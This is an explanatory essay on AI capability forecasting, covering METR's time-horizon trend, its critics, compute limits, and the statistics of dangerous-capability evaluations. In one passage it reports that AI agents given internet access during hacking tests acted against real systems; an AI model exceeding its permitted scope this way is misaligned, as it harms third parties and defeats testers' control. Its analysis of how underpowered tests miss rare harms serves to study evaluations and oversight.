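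The graph shows time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four filenames, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a financial program run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

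Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on their own estimates. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

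Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives one half, so the model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

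Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means that horizons double at regular intervals. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish much faster than people. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80 per cent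 success were four to six times shorter than those for 50 per cent, which for o3 means between 18 and 28 minutes.

The pace of the trend is better established than any single horizon, because a task suite that happens to be too easy raises the figures for all models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the forecast date of any milestone by only a little over four months.

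METR has had to keep adding longer tasks to its test suite. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results, which include new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and those of public models reached up to 27 hours.

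### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

27 × 2^(m/d) hours

The table compares the recent pace with the seven-month pace that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

| Time after November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | about 270 hours | about 89 hours |
| Two years | about 2,700 hours | about 290 hours |

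METR counts 167 hours as a month of work. Public models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027 at the faster pace, and around the middle of 2028 if progress immediately returned to its old, slower pace. Even the later date is at the early end of the range Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025, which ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031. After two years, however, models would handle tasks of under two months at the slower pace and well over a year at the faster one.

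Simple extrapolation has a good recent record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of task that the leading model would complete half the time. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. Cotra raised her central estimate to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and gave a 60 per cent chance that the answer would lie between about 15 and 40. A few weeks later METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wrote that she now thought her forecast was too low, and that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour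 tasks by December.

The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original estimate. METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but the trend line seems to have been a better guide than one impressive new result.

Some forecasters expect the trend to speed up, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows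 development, a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI ones.

This forecast depends heavily on one number that outsiders cannot check. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so anyone who adopts the forecast is trusting METR's reading of documents that few others have seen.

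### Following a trend without understanding it

Extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue without giving a reason. The blogger Scott Alexander offered one in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He was responding to a common objection to AI forecasts, that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. Alexander agrees, but points out that this doesn't establish when the flattening will start. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but both trends continued for years. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted flattening curves to METR's horizons, and the next model released exceeded their forecast.

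Alexander accepts that trends can end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer and an economist could have predicted this, and Alexander thinks the best forecast always comes from understanding the process behind a trend.

For people who do not understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. His example is a passerby who sees a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

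The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the life of the trend. Suppose that the trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in all. The fraction of its life already over, T/L, is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). Therefore

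P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old. It has a 7/9 chance, or 78 per cent, of lasting at least two more years, and a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another seven.

Under Lindy's law, as under Keynes's convention that things will go on as they are, anyone who doubts that a trend will continue has to give reasons. Keynes was describing a habit of investors, who assume that things will go on indefinitely. Alexander, however, recommends the law as a way to set odds, and his formula gives a seven-year trend only a 26 per cent chance of lasting another 20 years. The formula therefore gives little support to a company that signs a 20-year lease on a data centre because AI has been improving.

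The result depends on the date from which we count the trend's age. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's evidence puts that change in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, so the faster pace is about two years old and has an even chance of changing within the next two. It might speed up, as Lifland and colleagues expect, or fall back to the seven-month doubling time.

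The formula's result also depends on measuring scaling in years rather than dollars. A forecaster could just as well assume that the observer arrives at a random point in the total spending. If cumulative spending doubles every year, the formula then gives even odds that scaling will end within a year. Keynes found the same difficulty in treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Choosing between years and dollars requires some knowledge of what drives the trend, which the formula doesn't provide.

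Mortgage analysts in 2005 could have used the same rule. National house prices had gone 33 years without a fall, so the rule would have given about a 6 per cent chance that the run would end within two years. Lehman's analysts gave their meltdown scenario a 5 per cent chance.

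## Where the scaling trend could break or mislead

People who rely on the scaling trend usually assume that METR's time-horizon curve will keep rising, that the curve is a guide to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that inputs such as chips and data centres will keep growing fast enough to sustain it. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right, so each needs its own evidence.

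### A forecast that the curve would flatten

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton business school, argued that the curve might already be bending. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the S-shaped curve

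h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date, σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set where and how steeply the curve climbs. The curve steepens until its inflection point, then flattens toward γ. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and put its inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

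An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the fitted curve should level off at roughly double those figures, around four hours.

The early date comes largely from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. With horizons in minutes, missing GPT-5's by a tenth adds about 190 to the total error, while predicting zero for GPT-4, which managed about four minutes, adds only 16. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison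 is unfair because METR was minimising something else. METR has a different reason for rejecting S-curves, which is that the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

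The first part, b, is the base model's ability, and r is what reasoning adds, which is zero for models that do not reason. Each follows its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, gains from reasoning can keep the product rising as the base model levels off. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's old projection until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

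Ge and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of their model, where several evenly spaced S-curves multiply together, growth starts out exponential, weakens as each technology matures, and ends after the last one. Doubling times in that version can only lengthen, but METR's have shortened from about seven months to 3.6. The fuller model can allow for this because a new technology speeds up growth for a while when it arrives.

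They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that data alone cannot in general rule out either alternative. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached much the same conclusion by fitting four reasonable models to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Choosing between such curves requires a reason from outside the data, such as a view on whether another breakthrough is coming.

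### What happened after February

When the paper appeared, METR's graph already included a model above the four-hour ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, but the data that Ge and colleagues used stopped one model earlier. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives its 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is above four hours.

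The two-part model's forecast didn't hold for much longer. It roughly agreed with METR's projection until early July 2026, when doubling every seven months from o3 or GPT-5 gives a horizon of seven or eight hours. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February. By November, the seven-month pace gave a horizon of 11 to 13 hours and the two-part model gave less, but public models had reached up to 27 hours.

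METR switched to harder tasks in between, so these comparisons are rough, but the gap is probably too wide for that change to explain. The plateau did not appear when Ge and colleagues projected it would. This doesn't refute their broader idea, because anyone can fit a new S-curve with a later inflection point or add a third technology to explain 2026. Believers in scaling make a similarly flexible claim when they say that developers will always find another method, and neither claim can be proven wrong unless it specifies a date.

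### What an hour on the graph is worth

Even if the curve continues, the horizons on it are much less certain than the pace at which they double. For example, METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures in a November reanalysis, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

The professionals who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones. If so, the recorded times for the harder tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, the published horizons of recent models are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

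The newest measurements are the least robust. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models by less. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, its measured horizon depends on the few it fails.

Even a perfectly measured horizon might not rise in step with ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the record of which models solved each of METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard the task is for AI, then compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps are tenfold and look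 the same on the graph.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their own measure of ability matches METR's horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale. But they worry that the relationship between time and difficulty may not stay steady for longer tasks. Models could go through several doublings with little real gain if difficulty again rises only slightly with task length, or improve a great deal while the graph barely moves if difficulty rises steeply.

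Capability has no natural unit, so a test can show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. The table shows an invented series of models on three scales. It uses METR's formula and assumes that a model's horizon for 80 per cent success is a fifth of its horizon for 50 per cent.

| Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Chance of success on a four-hour task |
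|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 23% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 77% |
| 64 hours | 6 | 92% |
| 256 hours | 8 | 97% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the left one shows explosive growth, the middle one steady growth and the right one a plateau. Which scale matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares about the last few points of reliability, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

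Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of cases an AI model either always succeeded at a task or always failed. The figure would be about 60 per cent if METR's basic model were right and every attempt were independent. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

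METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with instructions that someone new to a project could follow and an answer that a program can check. METR says most jobs are messier, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

For their November results, Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

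Over a year, METR's rating of models at designing evaluations rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

How much this matters depends on the risk. An attacker can find out at once whether hacking code works, so progress on checkable tasks is probably a fair guide to the danger from hacking. Running a research programme means choosing which questions to pursue, and those choices may take months to prove right or wrong, so the curve is a weaker guide to when AI could take over AI research.

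### Benchmark hours and office hours

Companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

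The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI models' benchmark results and their performance inside companies discredits the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated models' horizons, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. He then compared these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's method gave a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents were 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

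The larger ratios are too high because the 26.7 hours came from an extrapolation. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours in November was for 50 per cent success. Horizons for 80 per cent success have usually been four to six times shorter, which would be about five to seven hours. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, much closer to what Naam found when comparing the same models.

The gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon for 50 per cent success is probably near two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 13 times that. OpenAI's internal horizon seems to be about a tenth as long at 80 per cent success as at 50 per cent, a steeper drop than on METR's tasks. Many failures at OpenAI may therefore have little to do with a task's length.

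METR (2026) warned in January that its benchmark curve has too few parameters to fit the 80 per cent horizon separately from the 50 per cent one, so a model's 80 per cent horizon can appear to shrink when the model gets better at the hardest tasks. Moss thinks METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. If Naam's estimates carry over that error, correcting it would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

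In an addendum, Naam discusses another objection, that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks at any length.

People who still trust the trend can also point to how fast the internal figures are rising. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October. Naam replies that the horizon for 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both can be true if the range of work agents can do is growing faster than their reliability.

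The rise is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. In an earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI said in September that agents were taking on more complex work and succeeding more often. The success rate understates the improvement if the tasks are getting harder, but overstates it if researchers are learning which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI added that its overall research would probably not speed up as much as these measures.

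Naam's data are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of dependable office work. They are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because they cover only a few months and two companies. Anthropic has published nothing comparable.

### Chips, buildings and the cost of training

The trend could also slow because its inputs stop growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth in time horizons has so far sped up despite this slowdown, so chip sales alone do not determine its pace.

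Chips have also become better suited to running agents. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to newer chip designs and expects it to slow.

A further slowdown in the growth of chip sales might return the trend to its old pace without ending it. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, doubling every nine months. If the relationship between these rates held and chip sales took 18 months to double, horizons would grow about 3.2-fold a year. They would then double about every seven months, as they did between 2019 and 2025. The relationship may not hold, since better methods also raise horizons and a developer can devote a larger share of its chips to one model.

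Growth in computing power could slow because larger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). A company can fill spare space in an existing data centre within months, but a very large new site needs land, power and years of work. If each tenfold increase in computing power takes two years, growth is about 3.2-fold a year. If the next one takes three years, growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year, even if no budget is cut. Investors must also commit to each site before they know what the last one earned.

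The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different doubt, about how much developers gain from using more computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he studied the charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The model needed about 100 times more computing power while answering to raise its score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord calculated that the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more computing power in training.

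Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were affordable at first because it made up so little of the cost of training. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the cost, multiplying it by ten adds 9 per cent to the total. Once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the whole model 5.5 times as expensive. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, predicted for this reason that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year, but the prediction has another year to run.

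AI systems may also supply more research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no strong diminishing returns when it studied Anthropic in October. If agents keep finding better training methods, progress could be faster than growth in the supply of chips. But METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

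### When to give up each assumption

The next year offers a clear test of the curve itself. If the best public model's time horizon is below 54 hours in November 2027, horizons will have taken more than a year to double from 27 hours, and anyone who expected the trend to continue should give up that view. Anyone who expects a plateau by then should do the same if a model passes 89 hours, which is what growth at the 2019 to 2025 pace would produce. A result in between would mean that progress had slowed but not stopped.

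METR would have to measure the old and new models on the same tasks, since a change of method could easily move a horizon from 54 hours to 89. It may also struggle to build tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can easily extend the benchmark beyond about 30 hours. If nobody can, the curve will no longer be useful evidence, whatever models can do.

People can test whether the curve measures what matters by comparing it with work outside the benchmark. At the current pace, horizons double twice in about seven months. If they do, but OpenAI's agents still complete only about half of two-to-four-hour tasks and METR's staff still find no AI-designed evaluation worth using, people should stop treating the horizon as a measure of how close AI is to doing research alone. Naam and others who think the benchmarks mislead should change their minds if internal horizons for 80 per cent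 success grow as fast as METR's over the same period.

Chip sales are one way to check the trend in inputs. If the doubling time for sales lengthens to 18 months and stays there for a year, slower forecasts should replace those based on the current pace. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months anyway, those who expected a chip shortage to slow progress were wrong about what drives it.

People who wrongly expect scaling to continue may build data centres that nobody needs, or restrict models that never become dangerous. Developers may also skimp on safety to stay ahead of rivals' models that will not arrive. People who wrongly expect a plateau will prepare too late. If a government takes two years to pass a law, horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time at the current pace, and the law would apply to models very different from those it was written for. An unused data centre mostly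 costs its investors money, whereas a dangerous model may be impossible to recall once released.

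## Whether evaluations catch dangerous capabilities

Leading developers run dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a frontier model, testing, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When the model can't do these tasks in testing, people tend to conclude that it lacks the ability, and the developer releases it partly on that basis. The researchers who first made the case for such tests warned against relying on them this much.

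### An early-warning system

In May 2023, 21 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing both what a model can do and how it tends to behave, so that dangerous models could be caught before they did damage. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Because somebody could misuse even a well-behaved model, it advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities alone would be enough to cause extreme harm.

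*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) presented to the public a plan for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which became known as an early warning system. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run, test the new model during training and again before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Bad results could delay the training or the release. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread copies of themselves and gather resources.

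In November 2023 the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test new frontier models before and after release. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the tests would give early warning of some risks but would not aim to declare any system "safe", and the institute would take no responsibility for release decisions. Within months the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before release. It now belongs to an international network with ten members (AI Security Institute, 2026).

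Companies have written capability tests into their own safety policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies link test results to safeguards, delays or pauses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks all use capability assessments in much the same way, to check a model for abilities named in advance and inform what the developer does next. In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

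The tests became routine within about three years of being proposed. Shevlane and colleagues had called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed "overtrust in evaluations" among its limitations.

### What a success proves

Completing a dangerous task in a test is enough to show that a model can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are critical of evaluations in general but accept this point. They call such a result a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much. Lower bounds have practical uses. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that usually require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level ones. Anyone planning a network's defences could act on that finding without knowing the models' upper limit.

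Unclear test results have also led companies to take precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out because Opus 4 had done much better than its predecessor on key tests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the worry was that a novice terrorist could use the model to make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, and then with GPT-5. In both cases it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for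 acting anyway.

Anthropic made its decision under its own commitment to adopt stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. This commitment reverses Keynes's convention of assuming that things will go on as they are, because the developer needs a specific reason to keep the weaker safeguards.

These decisions are the best evidence for the tests, but they are not confirmed detections, because nobody has established whether any of the three models would have helped a novice make a weapon. The rule also depends on the testers realising they are unsure. If a badly designed test had given Opus 4 a low score, Anthropic would have had no reason to act.

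### Zero successes

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task n times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Doctors know this as the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic statement that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

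| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

METR ran each model about eight times on each of its original software tasks. That is enough to plot a trend, but if a model failed all eight runs of a task, the result would not rule out a success rate of almost one in three.

Whether a 3 per cent rate matters depends on how often people try. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who run 100 trials without a success therefore have almost no assurance against an attacker who also makes 100 attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, they would need about 5,800 trials without a success.

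*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a statistical test of whether its success rate lies below some threshold. Among the published evaluations it examines, several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them. The models may still lack the capabilities, but the evaluations did not establish that.

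Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also show that testing several capabilities at once requires more trials of each. If a developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a model on any of ten capabilities, a simple correction allows each test only a 0.5 per cent chance of error. The 3 in the formula then becomes 5.3, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 5,300 clean trials for each capability.

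A harmless model can also fail such a test by bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.02 per cent, well under the 0.1 per cent limit, has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 trials. A test that reliably clears such models must be longer and allow an occasional success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a procedure that checks the results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough, which cuts the average number of trials by up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent. It cannot reduce the minimum of about 3,000 trials, because a model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent would too often get through a shorter run without a success. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out that the usual confidence intervals assume a fixed number of trials, so testers who use the results to decide when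 to stop have to plan for that.

All these figures assume independent trials, but on METR's tasks a model usually solved a given task either every time or never. If a tester runs ten tasks ten times each and sees no success, and every task is one that the model either always or never solves, the 100 runs amount to only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the success rate is then 26 per cent rather than 3.

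*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks with several steps, where what a clean run implies about an attacker's chances depends on how much progress a failed attempt wipes out. If an attack has three steps that each work one time in ten, and every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can resume from the last completed step, it takes about 30 tries. The paper derives guarantees for such cases, but they assume that the attacker's chances at each step are no better than those in the test.

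None of this makes a clean result worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much it should change someone's mind. Suppose that a model produces harmful answers either at some rate p or at half that rate. After n prompts without a harmful answer, the odds on the higher rate should be multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. An evaluator might start out thinking that a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at either of two rates, one double the other. If the model then gives no harmful answers on all 520 prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to 7 per cent if that rate is 1 in 100, but only to 44 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000 and 49 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000. A test of this size therefore gives good evidence about common harms but almost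 none about rare ones. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured whether help with mass-casualty weapons is that rare.

Kaur also shows that a few skilled attempts can replace many weaker ones. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. One failed attempt by this team is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that produce no harmful response, when the list is used to tell whether the model's rate of harmful responses is 1 in 1,000 or half that. The team's figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on skilled testers before buying more prompts.

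### Trials that resemble real attacks

The upper bound applies to attempts like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. Criminals' tasks do not come from that set, so the bound may not apply to them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) studied when tests in some settings can support a guarantee across many, and found that the number of tests required depends on a measure of how far apart the settings are.

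More realistic tests cost more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a client who wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said his company would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A hundred would cost $5 million to $10 million, and if a model exploited none of them, the upper bound on its success rate would still be about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

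Evaluations can also be dangerous in themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents internet access during hacking tests because real attackers would have it. After some agents acted against real systems, the institute tightened its controls on that access before resuming most of its testing. The new controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack. The problem is worse in biology, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and then have to argue that these are good substitutes.

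### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance in a test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of elicitation falling short. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. It exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Thousands more trials with the original set-up would only have made the 5 per cent figure more precise.

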